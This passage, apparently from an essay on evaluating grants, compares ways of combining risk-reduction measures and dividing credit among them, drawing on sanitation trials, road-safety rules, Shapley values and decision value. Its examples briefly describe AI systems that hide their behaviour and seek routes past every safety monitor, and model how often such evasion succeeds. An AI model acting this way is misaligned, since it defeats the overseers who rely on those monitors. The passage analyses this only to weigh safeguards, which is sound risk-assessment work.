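Researchers can test the product rule more directly in medicine, where they can randomly assign several measures separately and together. *Effects of water quality, sanitation, handwashing, and nutritional interventions on diarrhoea* (Luby, Rahman and colleagues, 2018) reports such a trial in rural Bangladesh, with 5,551 pregnant women grouped into 720 clusters of neighbouring homes. Some clusters received chlorine tablets for drinking water, some better latrines, and some handwashing stations with soap. Others received all three, a nutrition programme alone, all four, or nothing.

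Over the next two years, field workers twice asked mothers whether their young children had had diarrhoea in the past week. The ratios in the table compare each group with the control group and allow for differences between areas, so they do not exactly match the percentages.

| Programme | Children with diarrhoea | Ratio to control |
|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 5.7% | 1 |
| Water treatment | 4.9% | 0.89 |
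| Sanitation | 3.5% | 0.61 |
| Handwashing | 3.5% | 0.60 |
| Water, sanitation and handwashing | 3.9% | 0.69 |
| Nutrition | 3.5% | 0.64 |
| All four | 3.5% | 0.62 |

If each measure had prevented the same share of cases whatever else was in place, the ratio for the first three together would have been 0.89 × 0.61 × 0.60, or 0.33, which means diarrhoea would have fallen by 67%. It actually fell by 31%, which is no better than sanitation or handwashing alone. For all four programmes, the same calculation gives 0.21, but the observed ratio was 0.62.

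The separate effects are uncertain, and the effect of water treatment could be zero. But the gap between 0.33 and 0.69 is roughly 2.7 standard errors, calculated from the published margins of error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

The evidence suggests that the result was not due to families struggling to keep up three new habits at once. About 80% of homes had detectable chlorine in their stored water whether they had received the tablets alone or with the other measures, and about 90% had soap at the handwashing station in both cases. However, these checks show only that the supplies were there, not how often people used them.

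Luby and colleagues suggest that germs may have been spreading very little by some of the usual routes. Diarrhoea was much rarer in the control group than the 10% they had expected. If most of the remaining cases came from sources that none of the measures could block, handwashing alone might have prevented nearly all the cases that the measures could prevent. This resembles the world in which every monitor fails, because in both, further barriers cannot lower the risk below the share that none of them can stop.

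Grateful mothers may also have under-reported diarrhoea out of courtesy, though this probably does not explain the whole result. If visits from a health worker had cut reported cases by a third without any real improvement, every programme would have appeared to work, and the combination would have appeared to work no better. But mothers who received a programme did not report fewer bruises or grazes, and those who received only water treatment reported nearly as much diarrhoea as the control group.

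The same programmes may have combined differently in preventing deaths. About 4.7% of children in the control group died, compared with 3.8% in the nutrition group and 2.9% in the group with all four programmes. Children who received water, sanitation and handwashing but no nutrition died at a similar rate to the control group. If these figures are right, nutrition and the other three programmes are complements in preventing deaths, though they are substitutes in preventing diarrhoea. The researchers had not planned mortality as a main outcome and the result was only just statistically significant, so it could easily be due to chance. Even so, an evaluator should specify the outcome before calling two projects substitutes.

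Luby and colleagues do not expect the diarrhoea result to hold everywhere, since germs spread by different routes in different places and years. But the earlier trials that compared single and combined measures also found no significant extra benefit from combining them. Luby and colleagues suggest that giving one cheap measure to more people might prevent more illness than giving several to fewer people.

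### Combining road-safety measures

Road engineers face the same question when they improve a dangerous road in more than one way. They typically multiply the improvements' crash modification factors (CMFs), where a CMF is the share of crashes that remain after an improvement. Gross and Hamidi (2011), in *Investigation of Existing and Alternative Methods for Combining Multiple CMFs*, explain that US guidance uses this method, but warn that it probably overstates the benefit when two improvements address the same crashes. Street lighting and more reflective road markings, for example, both prevent crashes at night.

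A 2003 survey found that US states used very different rules for combining the effects of several improvements. Seven states multiplied any number of factors together. South Carolina counted only the most effective improvement. Alabama counted the full effect of the first improvement, half the effect of the second, a third of the effect of the third, and so on. Few studies had measured improvements in combination, so the states had little data for choosing among these rules.

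Rune Elvik, a Norwegian road-safety researcher, looked for studies of the combined effects of safety measures in *An exploratory analysis of models for estimating the combined effects* (2009). He compared multiplying the measures' effects with a rule in which the most effective measure weakens the others. The few studies he found were consistent with both. A study of a large safety programme in Victoria, Australia, between 1990 and 1996 indicated that the measures weakened one another.

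Elvik (2014), in *Problems in determining the optimal use of road safety measures*, gives the formula for this "dominant" rule. If R<sub>i</sub> is the share of accidents that remains after measure i alone, and R<sub>min</sub> is the smallest of these shares, then

share remaining after all measures = (R<sub>1</sub> × R<sub>2</sub> × … × R<sub>n</sub>)<sup>R<sub>min</sub></sup>

Suppose three measures, each on its own, leave 70%, 60% and 50% of accidents. Multiplying these shares gives a predicted fall of 79%, while the dominant rule gives 54%. *Implementing evidence-based road safety measures* (Elvik and Hoye, 2022) adds a more cautious "double dominant" rule, which in its example uses the product of the two smallest shares as the exponent.

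We can compare these rules with the Bangladeshi result, although Elvik designed them for roads.

| Method | Fall in diarrhoea from water, sanitation and handwashing |
|---|---|
| Adding the separate effects | 90% |
| Multiplying | 67% |
| Dominant rule | 49% |
| Counting only the best measure | 40% |
| Double dominant rule | 34% |
| Observed | 31% (plausible range 10% to 47%) |

The double dominant rule comes closest, but a single trial is little reason to adopt it, and South Carolina's much simpler rule also falls within the range. The dominant rule can also give absurd answers. Containment (C) leaves 50% of the risk and the incident-response team leaves 80%, so the rule predicts that together they leave (0.5 × 0.8)<sup>0.5</sup>, or 63%, which is more than containment leaves alone. The rule roughly allows for overlap but does not describe how overlap arises.

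When engineers understand how safety measures work, they can estimate the combined effect better than a general formula can. Elvik's example is intelligent speed adaptation, an in-car system that helps drivers keep to the speed limit. In Norway, this system, speed cameras and more police enforcement were each worth the cost when considered separately. But Elvik argues that once every car has the system, the cameras and police checks have no speeding left to prevent.

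Elvik estimated that a full set of worthwhile measures would prevent 164 of Norway's 236 annual road deaths if their separate effects were added. Multiplying gave 120, and the dominant rule gave 108. These are modelled figures, so they show how much the choice of rule matters but not which rule is right.

Road-safety researchers call the effect of a measure used alone its first-order effect. The European Commission's *Promising road safety measures based on cost-benefit analyses* lists these effects for Norway and says that they "cannot be added, but they can be compared". The comparison is reliable only for choosing a single measure. The speed cameras looked worthwhile by their first-order effect but became pointless after the first purchase. Likewise, a second monitor has a larger first-order effect than a computing cap, 10 points to 6, but is the worse choice once the first monitor exists.

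### What carries over to unprecedented risks

The trials and road studies give a funder reason to doubt multiplication when several projects address the same problem, but they do not supply a standard discount. In Bangladesh, three measures achieved less than half of what multiplication predicted, while in the Tanzanian school trial, two programmes together achieved more than the sum of their separate effects. An evaluator therefore has to work out how the projects interact before choosing a formula, and cannot rely on an average of past trials.

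The sizes of the effects carry over even less well. Unlike germs, a human attacker or a capable AI system trying to avoid detection might look for a route that every measure has left open. Against such an adversary, a weakness that two barriers share would cause more failures than it does in tests with randomly chosen threats.

Researchers can measure some shared failures in advance by trying several safeguards on the same planted threats and counting how often all of them fail. This is more informative than a separate failure rate for each safeguard, but confirming a very low rate takes many tests. In one of Chen's experiments, there was no question out of 130 that every model failed, which shows only that the true rate of joint failure is probably below 3%. By the same calculation, it would take about 3,700 tests without a joint failure to show that the rate is below one in a thousand.

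More tests would not help if all of them took place in the easy world. Suppose researchers test the two monitors on today's systems, which hide their behaviour badly. Each monitor misses 10% of threats and 1% get past both, as independence predicts. These measurements would be correct, but they would not reveal that 81% of threats from systems that hide well would get past both monitors.

The funder therefore has to judge how likely the hard world is before choosing between a second monitor and the computing cap.

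| Chance of the hard world | Risk with one monitor | Removed by a second monitor | Removed by the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.6% | 1.8 points | 1.1 points |
| 25% | 6% | 1.8 points | 1.8 points |
| 50% | 10% | 1.8 points | 3 points |
| 90% | 16.4% | 1.8 points | 4.9 points |

With these numbers, the second monitor stops 9% of all threats in either world. In the easy world it stops 90% of the 10% that get past the first monitor, and in the hard world it stops 10% of the 90% that do. The cap stops 30% of whatever gets past the first monitor, which is 3% of all threats in the easy world and 27% in the hard world. If both cost the same, a funder should buy the cap if they think the chance of the hard world is above one in four, and the second monitor if they think it is lower.

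## Dividing credit among grants

In the example with equally likely easy and hard worlds, two monitors together lower the risk from 20% to 8.2%, a reduction of 11.8 percentage points. Either monitor alone would lower it by 10 points, but once both exist, removing one would raise it by only 1.8. Suppose a different funder paid for each monitor, and each funder must report what its grant achieved. If both report 10 points, their claims sum to 20, and if both report 1.8, they sum to 3.6. Both figures are calculated correctly, but neither total equals the 11.8 points that the monitors achieved together.

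### Three credit rules

The 10 points are a first-in effect, which is what a project achieves if no other project in the set exists. The 1.8 points are a last-in effect, which is what would be lost if the project alone were removed from the full set. The last-in effect is also the project's counterfactual effect after the fact, because it compares the world as it turned out with the same world minus one project. If N is the full set of projects, then

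first-in effect of A = v({A})

last-in effect of A = v(N) − v(N without A)

When A and B are the only projects, their last-in effects sum to

[v({A, B}) − v({B})] + [v({A, B}) − v({A})] = v({A, B}) + [v({A, B}) − v({A}) − v({B})]

The final bracket is the interaction between A and B, so

sum of last-in effects = joint effect + interaction

Rearranging the definition of the interaction gives a similar result for the other rule:

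sum of first-in effects = joint effect − interaction

Both sums are therefore correct only if the interaction is zero. Otherwise, one is too high and the other too low by the same amount, so if we credit each project with the average of its first-in and last-in effects, the credits always sum to the joint effect. For two projects, this average is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in the early 1950s to divide the gains of a group of cooperating players. For any number of projects, a project's Shapley value is its added effect averaged over every order in which the projects could have arrived.

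| Pair | Joint effect | Interaction | First-in effects | Last-in effects | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool (T) and rule (R) | 10 | +7 | 2 + 1 = 3 | 9 + 8 = 17 | 5.5 + 4.5 = 10 |
| Containment (C) and response team (D) | 12 | −2 | 10 + 4 = 14 | 8 + 2 = 10 | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| Two monitors | 11.8 | −8.2 | 10 + 10 = 20 | 1.8 + 1.8 = 3.6 | 5.9 + 5.9 = 11.8 |

When projects are complements, last-in reports add up to more than the total reduction. The funders of T and R could each truthfully report what the world would lose without their project, and together they would claim 17 points of a 10-point reduction. The reports add up to too little when projects are substitutes, and the monitors' funders would together claim less than a third of the reduction they paid for.

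### The tool, the rule and containment

Three projects can be added in six different orders. Together, T, R and C lower the risk from 20% to 5%, or by 15 percentage points. The table shows how much each project lowers the risk when it is added.

| Order of arrival | Fall in risk | T adds | R adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T, R, C | 20% → 18% → 10% → 5% | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| T, C, R | 20% → 18% → 9% → 5% | 2 | 4 | 9 |
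| R, T, C | 20% → 19% → 10% → 5% | 9 | 1 | 5 |
| R, C, T | 20% → 19% → 9.5% → 5% | 4.5 | 1 | 9.5 |
| C, T, R | 20% → 10% → 9% → 5% | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| C, R, T | 20% → 10% → 9.5% → 5% | 4.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Average (Shapley value) | | 3.83 | 3.08 | 8.08 |

Every row sums to 15 points, so the averages do too, apart from rounding.

Listing the orders soon becomes impractical, because ten projects have more than 3.6 million of them. *MACIE* (2025), which describes a method for explaining how groups of AI agents produce an outcome, gives the general formula. For project i in a set of n projects,

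Shapley value of i = sum, over every set S that leaves out i, of [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)]

Here |S| is the number of projects in S. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i, and the second is what i then adds. With three projects, T arrives first in a third of the orders, just after R alone in a sixth, just after C alone in a sixth, and last in a third. Its Shapley value is therefore

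2/3 + 9/6 + 1/6 + 4.5/3 = 3.83 points

| Rule | T | R | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-in | 2 | 1 | 10 | 13 |
| Last-in | 4.5 | 4 | 5 | 13.5 |
| Shapley | 3.83 | 3.08 | 8.08 | 15 |

C ranks above R under all three rules, but the margin varies widely. Its first-in effect is ten times R's, while its last-in effect is only a quarter larger.

The first-in sum of 13 is close to 15 only because large errors partly cancel. Adding first-in effects leaves out the interactions between T and R (+7), T and C (−1), and R and C (−0.5). It also leaves out a three-way term of −3.5, which arises because containment halves the interaction between T and R from 7 points to 3.5. These four terms sum to +2, the gap between 13 and 15.

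The four terms also give a second way to calculate the Shapley values. Climate scientists face a similar problem when they use computer models to divide a temperature change among carbon dioxide, ice sheets, vegetation and other factors. *Climate-model factor separation with Shapley values and efficient sampling* (2026) points out that dividing each interaction term equally among the factors that generate it gives the same values. T gets its own 2 points, half of +7, half of −1 and a third of −3.5, for a total of 3.83, as before.

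*Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) notes that individual Shapley values do not reveal synergies or redundancies. T and R would still have values of 5.5 and 4.5 if they were unrelated projects that each achieved that much alone. A funder who backed only T would then get 5.5 points instead of 2.

### Causes of disease that sum to more than 100%

Epidemiologists calculate a similar quantity called the attributable fraction, the share of a disease's cases that would disappear if nobody had a particular exposure, such as smoking. It is a last-in effect, calculated for an exposure and disease cases instead of a project and risk.

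These fractions can total more than 100% because a case may need several causes. The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman proposed a model of this in 1976. According to *Educational note*, he called a combination of causes "sufficient" if it inevitably produces the disease, and he called its members "component causes". In a young woman, for example, the combination behind a heart attack may include both smoking and oral contraceptives. Suppose 100 women had heart attacks that each required both. Eliminating either cause would have prevented all 100, so each cause has an attributable fraction of 100%, and the two total 200%. If each heart attack had required five components, the total would be 500%. The last-in effects of T and R total more than 100% in the same way, as they are 90% and 80% of the pair's joint effect.

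Not every excess total comes from interaction. *Attributing the burden of cancer at work* gives an example in which 20% of people have an exposure that doubles their risk of cancer, and a different 30% have one that triples it. It attributes 16.7% of cases to the first exposure and 37.5% to the second, a total of 54.2%, although removing both would prevent only 44.4% of cases. Nobody has both exposures, so interaction can't explain the excess. Among 1,000 people with a basic risk of 1%, there would be 18 cases, of which the first exposure causes 2 and the second 6. The correct fractions are therefore 2/18 and 6/18, which sum to 44.4%. The 16.7% is 2/12, which leaves the second exposure's 6 cases out of the total. This is an error in the baseline, like that of a funder who ignores the other 990 grants.

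Epidemiologists have a method for dividing credit among overlapping causes that amounts to the Shapley value. *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects* describes a proposal by Eide and Gefeller to add risk factors one at a time and record how much each raises the share of cases explained. In one study, smoking alone accounted for 41.2% of chronic cough, and smoking and dust at work together accounted for 51.2%, so dust gets 10% if it is added second. Because the result depends on the order, Eide and Gefeller average over all possible orders. If dust alone accounted for, say, 16%, smoking's average would be 38.2% and dust's 13%, which sum to 51.2%. When there are too many orders to calculate, *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions* recommends averaging over at least 1,000 random ones.

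*Unraveling Causality* distinguishes the question "why does it happen?", which Rothman's model addresses, from "what if?", which a counterfactual comparison addresses. A doctor who wants to prevent heart attacks can ask what would happen if women stopped smoking, and the answer does not depend on how we divide responsibility between cigarettes and contraceptives. Dividing responsibility is part of explaining what has already happened.

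### Sempere's case for Shapley values

Many donors who try to do as much good as possible measure their impact by the last-in effect, which they usually call counterfactual impact. Nuño Sempere argued against this practice in his 2019 post *Shapley values: Better than counterfactuals*.

In one of Sempere's examples, Alice and Bob each have $1,000. They can jointly fund a $2,000 project that produces 15 units of good, or each fund a separate $1,000 project that produces 10. If they fund the joint project, each has a counterfactual impact of 15, because the project needs money from both. If they fund separate projects, each has a counterfactual impact of 10. Each would therefore report more impact from the joint project, even though the separate projects produce more good in total (20 units rather than 15). Their Shapley values are 7.5 each for the joint project and 10 each for the separate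 projects, so by this measure each has more impact under the plan that does more good.

Counterfactual impact can also understate a contribution. Newton and Leibniz invented calculus independently at roughly the same time, so the world would still have had it if only one of them had invented it. Each therefore has a counterfactual impact of zero, but the Shapley value gives each half the credit. Sempere applies the same reasoning to harm. If ten people each release a dangerous AI model and the first release does all the damage, each can say that the other nine would have done it anyway. The Shapley value assigns each a tenth of the damage.

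Funders often influence one another's spending, and Sempere's numbers for two such cases resemble those for T and R and for C and D. In the first case, the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF) spends $1 million on bednets, which leads the Gates Foundation to add $400,000 that it would otherwise have spent half as effectively. In the second, AMF's $1 million replaces $500,000 that the British aid department would have spent on the nets and now spends half as effectively elsewhere. The values are in dollars' worth of bednets.

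| Case | Total | Last-in effects | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMF attracts money from Gates | $1.4 million | $1.2 million + $0.4 million = $1.6 million | $1.1 million + $0.3 million |
| AMF displaces the aid department's money | $1.25 million | $0.75 million + $0.25 million = $1 million | $0.875 million + $0.375 million |

The Shapley value is also the only rule with certain attractive properties. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) lists four:

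- Efficiency: the credits sum to the joint effect.
- Missingness: a project that never adds anything to any combination gets no credit.
- Symmetry: projects that add the same amount to every combination get the same credit.
- Linearity: if the joint effect is the sum of two parts, such as accidents prevented and misuse prevented, a project's credit is the sum of its credits for the two parts.

The last-in effect fails the first of these conditions. Only the Shapley value meets all four, but a funder could reasonably ask why credit should sum to the total. The requirement makes sense for dividing a prize, since the judges cannot pay out more money than they have. But the effects of removing each project do not have to share a fixed total. For the same 10-point reduction, it can be true both that the risk would be 9 points higher without the tool and that it would be 8 points higher without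 the rule.

### Who counts as a player

The Shapley value depends on who counts as a player, and the facts about the projects do not settle that. Sempere acknowledges this with an invented example. The government of an Indian state spends $60 million to vaccinate 3 million people, and a charity spends $100,000 on reminders that bring in another 500,000. With two players, they split the extra 500,000 equally, so the charity gets credit for 250,000 vaccinations at $0.40 each. If we instead count the government as ten agencies, all of them essential, the charity gets one eleventh of the 500,000, or about 45,000 vaccinations at $2.20 each. The charity's cost per vaccination rises more than fivefold only because the evaluator divided the government into more players. Sempere points out that the charity looks cheaper than the agencies either way, but a different example could change the ranking.

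The calculation for T, R and C has the same problem. Suppose two funders each pay half the cost of the tool, and neither half is useful without the other. If we count both funders as players, each gets 2.13 points, so the tool's total credit rises from 3.83 to 4.25 while the rule's falls from 3.08 to 2.21. A project can therefore gain credit by having more indispensable funders. Or suppose the incident-response team already exists. T's share is 3.07 points if we treat the team as part of the background and 3.41 if we treat it as a fourth player.

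A player can also earn credit without doing anything. In Sempere's hiring example, several equally good people apply for a job that is worth 100 units if filled. With three applicants, the organisation gets 75 units and each applicant gets 8.33, including the two who do not get the job. They receive credit because the Shapley value includes imaginary cases in which the other applicants do not exist, and in those cases each of them would have been essential. Similarly, Sempere's rule for calculus would give Leibniz half the credit even if he had been able to invent it but never did.

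The calculation also requires many facts that nobody can observe. Three projects have eight possible combinations, including the one with no projects, and only one of the eight occurs. Ten projects have 1,024 combinations, and twenty have more than a million. A last-in effect requires only one unobserved combination, the one in which the project is missing, and evaluators find even that hard to estimate.

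Sempere later gave this objection a lot of weight. In his review of funding thresholds, published in 2026 but written some years earlier, he calls randomised trials of existential-risk projects "impossible" and Shapley values "even more impossible", because they would require many alternative worlds instead of one. He recommends neither as a practical method but treats both as ideals to approximate. As a very rough approximation, he suggests reducing an estimate of impact in proportion to the number of people or steps the result needed.

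That shortcut is exact if every contributor is indispensable. If four organisations must all act to save one life, each has a last-in effect of one life and a Shapley value of a quarter of a life. The shortcut is roughly right for T and R as a pair, where half of T's last-in effect is 4.5 points and its Shapley value is 5.5. For substitutes, it increases the error. Each monitor's last-in effect is 1.8 points, already below its Shapley value of 5.9, and halving it gives 0.9.

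### Parfit's rescue missions

If shares of a total are a good guide to action, people who pursue the largest share should produce good outcomes. The philosopher Derek Parfit tested this idea in "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

In his first example, a flood has trapped a hundred miners, and four people on a platform can raise the lift that will save them. Three are already going. You could join them, or you could go elsewhere and save ten other people by yourself, in which case a fifth person will take your place on the platform. If you join, your equal share of the hundred lives is 25, compared with ten if you go elsewhere. But the miners will be saved either way, so maximising your own share would mean letting the ten other people die.

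In the second example nobody can replace you, and you could save fifty people elsewhere. Your share of the rescue is still 25, so apparently you should save the fifty, in which case the hundred die. Parfit concludes that you should instead ask how your choice changes the number of people saved. That gives the right answer in both cases. If you join the rescue instead of going elsewhere, ten fewer people are saved in the first example and fifty more in the second.

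A defender of Shapley values could reply that Parfit's examples do not refute them, because an equal share of the total isn't always a Shapley value. In the first example, the fifth person should also count as a player. Any four of the five can raise the lift, so each gets credit for 20 lives. But that is more than ten, so you would still join.

The defender can do better by valuing each group according to the most lives its members could save between them, including by sending you elsewhere. You then add 10 lives if you arrive first, second or third, and 100 if you arrive fourth. If you arrive fifth, you add 10 by going elsewhere and nothing by joining the others on the platform. The average is 28 if you go elsewhere and 26 if you join, so the Shapley value is now higher for the right choice. However, to set up the calculation, the evaluator first had to work out that the best plan for all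 five people is to send you elsewhere, so you already know what to do without the Shapley value.

When a project is nearly fully funded and another donor is ready to provide the rest, a funder's money would do more elsewhere, even though a share of the credit for a valuable project may look attractive.

### Credit and decisions

Davidmanheim's *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* (2023) called the Shapley value the "indisputably correct" way to think about counterfactual value when people cooperate. Its main example was COVID-19 vaccines. Suppose three teams each have an independent 50% chance of developing one. Each team has a 12.5% chance of being the only one to succeed, so if each counts only that chance, the three together account for 37.5%. The chance that at least one succeeds is 87.5%. In his view, funders who relied on the 12.5% could reject all three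 teams even when a vaccine was clearly worth the money.

A commenter, tobycrisford, replied that 12.5% is the right figure for a team that knows the other two will go ahead. If the others might drop out, the figure is higher. He supposed that success is worth 8 units and each attempt costs 2 units.

| Teams that try | Chance of success | Expected value | Cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
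| One | 50% | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Two | 75% | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Three | 87.5% | 7 | 6 | 1 |

One or two teams should try. But with three teams available, each has a Shapley value of 7/3 − 2, or a third of a unit, after costs. If teams act whenever their Shapley value is positive, all three will try, for a net value of 1. Vasco Grilo corrected a mistake in the first version of this calculation, but the conclusion did not change. Grilo added that a positive value only means trying is better than doing nothing, and that teams should compare trying with their other options.

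These numbers also support Davidmanheim's worry. If each team assumes that the other two will go ahead, it expects to add 1 unit at a cost of 2, so nobody tries and the net value is zero. But tobycrisford's solution was for the teams to talk and agree on who should try. They can then choose the best row of the table without calculating anybody's share.

Alice and Bob can do the same. If Bob has already paid $1,000 towards the joint project, Alice's $1,000 produces 15 units there and only 10 elsewhere, so she should join him, although her Shapley value from joining is 7.5. If neither has decided, they should agree to fund the separate projects. The philosopher Toby Ord made a similar point about Sempere's post, suggesting that Shapley values suit cases in which other people's decisions are still "live". Davidmanheim agreed but thought large donors are usually in that position, because other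 donors will react to what they do next year. Grilo noted that when only one person's decision is live, the Shapley value equals the counterfactual effect. Shapley values can therefore lead to good decisions if the evaluator correctly identifies whose decisions are live, but as tobycrisford answered, so can counterfactual reasoning if the evaluator correctly predicts what others will do.

Michael St. Jules put the objection most generally in comments on the same post, where he asked what a donor should maximise. If donors maximise their own Shapley value, they may do fully redundant work for the credit. If they maximise the sum of everyone's Shapley values, they are maximising the total value produced and have no reason to divide it first. On 21 March 2023 he wrote that Shapley values "won't help to decide which interventions to fund, except for indirect reasons". His examples were rewarding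 work after it has succeeded and judging a track record. Davidmanheim conceded that Shapley values were the wrong tool and edited his post. He still thought that advice to model counterfactuals better was unhelpful, because it does not explain how donors should cooperate.

A factor's share of the credit can be much larger than the effect of changing that factor alone. *Structural limits of single-barrier reform in algorithmic recourse*, a paper on a very different subject, models eleven obstacles that a person must get past to have a harmful automated decision corrected. In the basic model only 0.0018% of people succeed, and removing a single obstacle has almost no effect because the others remain. Yet the obstacle with the largest Shapley value, people's lack of legal knowledge, gets 11% of the credit for what removing all the obstacles would achieve. Teaching people the law would, on its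 own, achieve far less than 11% of that benefit. The paper therefore treats its shares as an allocation of credit and "not as a causal claim".

### Reporting a range instead of a share

The economist Jason Weitze argues that no single division of credit is correct. *Causal Attribution Bounds* (2025) examines two causes, the first of which may influence the second. Weitze considers a rule reasonable if it gives each cause the effect it has by itself, plus any share, from none to all, of the effect of their interaction. He proves that these rules, and no others, satisfy four basic conditions, one of which is that a cause with no effect gets no credit. They include the Shapley value and the rules that give the whole interaction to one cause or the other.

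His conditions exclude some popular rules. Advertisers often use "last-touch" attribution, which credits a sale entirely to the last advertisement the customer saw, even if that advertisement did not influence the purchase. A funder applies the same rule if it claims all 10 points of T and R's joint effect because its grant completed the pair.

Weitze recommends reporting the lowest and highest credit that any reasonable rule would give. If neither project influences whether the other exists, these limits are a project's first-in and last-in effects. T would get between 2 and 9 points, and R between 1 and 8. C, paired with D, would get between 8 and 10, a narrower range because C and D interact only slightly.

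The range widens if one project brings about the other. Suppose legislators adopted the inspection rule only because the tool had made it practical. Without T there would be no R either, so T's credit could be as high as 10 points and R's as low as zero. The Shapley value also becomes ambiguous. T gets 5.5 points if we hold the rule fixed when we imagine removing the tool, and 6 if we let the rule disappear with it.

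Weitze applied the method to two experiments. In the first, people read a news story about either Latino or European immigrants, and the researchers measured their anxiety and their attitudes to immigrants. The story and the anxiety together made attitudes more negative by 0.45 standard deviations. The story is credited with between 0.04 and 0.16 of this, depending on the rule, so someone could play down or exaggerate its influence by choosing the rule. The second experiment gave undernourished Jamaican toddlers extra food, play and stimulation, or both, and recorded their earnings as adults. The two programmes barely interacted, so stimulation is credited with between 0.172 and 0.178 on a logarithmic scale of earnings, whichever rule we use. The estimate is still imprecise, because this range covers only the choice of rule and leaves out the uncertainty in the data. With only 105 participants,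 the combined effect was not statistically significant.

Weitze covers only two causes, but a simple extension to three projects reports the smallest and largest amounts that each adds across all possible orders. In the original example, T gets between 1 and 9 points, R between 0.5 and 8, and C between 5 and 10. These ranges are wide, and a funder might find them unhelpful for comparing grantees, but they fairly show how much the choice of rule matters when projects are strong complements.

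Like St. Jules, Weitze thinks that people who can work out the best decision directly should do so, and use attribution mainly to communicate how several causes produced a result. The best decision can be obvious even when it's unclear how to divide the credit. For example, if T and R cost the same and a funder can afford both, they are worth buying together for the 10 points they produce, however we divide those points between them.

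### What a grant report can claim

Each rule is the answer to a different question about the tool.

| Question | Measure | Answer for T |
|---|---|---|
| What would the tool have achieved as the only project? | First-in effect | 2 points |
| What would we lose if the tool alone disappeared now? | Last-in effect | 4.5 points |
| How much credit should it get, if the credits of the three projects must sum to their joint effect? | Shapley value | 3.83 points |
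| What did the three projects achieve together? | Joint effect | 15 points |

The tool's funder can truthfully report that, with the rule and containment in place, the tool lowers the risk from 9.5% to 5%. The funder can also report that it supported one of three projects that together lowered the risk from 20% to 5%. But saying that the tool "reduced existential risk by 3.83 points" would be misleading, because adding the tool doesn't lower the risk by that amount in any of the six orders. The funder should call 3.83 points a share of the credit, and name the other projects and the method used to calculate it.

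If one foundation paid for all three projects, it can claim the full 15 points for its portfolio without dividing them. If three foundations paid for one project each, they can publish last-in effects of 4.5, 4 and 5 points, but readers should not add these up. A last-in effect of zero does not prove that a project was useless, since two projects that fully duplicate each other would both score zero.

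A last-in claim also needs a date and a list of the other projects, because a project's last-in effect can change even when the project does not. If legislators repealed the inspection rule, the tool's last-in effect would fall from 4.5 points to 1, even if the same developers kept using it in the same way.

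## Valuing a grant before others have acted

A funder deciding today whether to pay for the interpretability tool (T) does not know whether legislators will adopt the inspection rule (R). Leaving aside containment and the response team, T is worth 2 percentage points if legislators never adopt R and 9 if they do. For a funder who thinks R has a 30% chance of adoption, T's value is between the two.

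### Decision value

A grant's decision value is the amount by which it lowers expected risk, averaged over what others may do. Write S<sub>1</sub> for the other projects that will exist if the funder makes the grant, and S<sub>0</sub> for those that will exist if it does not. Both sets are uncertain, and for project i

decision value of i = average of v(S<sub>1</sub> and i) − average of v(S<sub>0</sub>)

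Suppose the rule has a 30% chance whether or not the tool exists. Without T, the expected risk is 0.3 × 19% + 0.7 × 20%, or 19.7%. With T, it is 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 18%, or 15.6%. T's decision value is therefore 4.1 points. For any chance p that R arrives,

decision value of T = 2 + 7 × p

The 2 is T's first-in effect, and the 7 is its interaction with R. When p is 50%, the formula gives 5.5 points, which is also T's Shapley value in the pair. But the Shapley value is a rule for dividing credit, so a funder can't use it to find out whether p is 50%.

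S<sub>1</sub> and S<sub>0</sub> differ when the grant changes what others do. If legislators share Dario Amodei's doubts about what a law should require, a working tool might make them more willing to act. If funding T raises the chance of R from 30% to 50%, the expected risk with T falls to 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 18%, or 14%, and T's decision value rises to 5.7 points. The extra 1.6 points are the 20-percentage-point increase in the chance of the rule multiplied by the 8 points by which the rule lowers risk once the tool exists.

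A grant can also discourage other funders. *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism* (Côté and Steuwer, 2022) contrasts two kinds of aid. A charity that builds a school may lead the government to invest less in education, whereas a charity that campaigns alongside the government against child marriage is more likely to strengthen the government's efforts. In the four-project example, suppose the incident-response team (D) would certainly go ahead by itself. Containment (C) then adds 8 points. If D's funder drops the team on hearing that C has money, C adds only 6, because the risk falls from 16% to 10% instead of 8%. C's funder should then also count whatever good D's funder does with the money saved.

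Funders can make their predictions about each other false by acting on them. Suppose two funders could each pay for containment, each thinks the other will do so with 80% probability, and each requires at least 3 points from a grant of this size. Each calculates that its own grant would add only 0.2 × 10, or 2 points, so both decline and nobody pays for containment. Both applied the formula correctly, but their predictions were wrong, and they would have corrected them if they had talked to each other.

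### Simulating projects together

With more than a few uncertain partners, an evaluator can use a Monte Carlo model, a program that draws the uncertain quantities at random thousands of times and averages the results. To value a grant this way, the program should simulate the projects together. In each run, it should

1. draw every uncertain fact that affects more than one project, once, and use the same draw for all of them;
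2. work out which other projects exist without the grant, and which exist with it;
3. calculate the risk in both cases from the joint effects of the projects; and
4. subtract the second risk from the first.

The decision value is the average of the differences. When funding T raises the chance of R from 30% to 50%, the program could draw one number between 0 and 1 in each run to represent how willing legislators are to act, with lower numbers meaning more willing.

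| Number drawn | Share of runs | Risk without T | Risk with T | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 30% | 19% (rule passes anyway) | 10% | 9 points |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 20% | 20% (no rule) | 10% (rule passes because of T) | 10 points |
| Above 0.5 | 50% | 20% (no rule) | 18% | 2 points |

The average is 0.3 × 9 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.5 × 2, or 5.7 points, as before.

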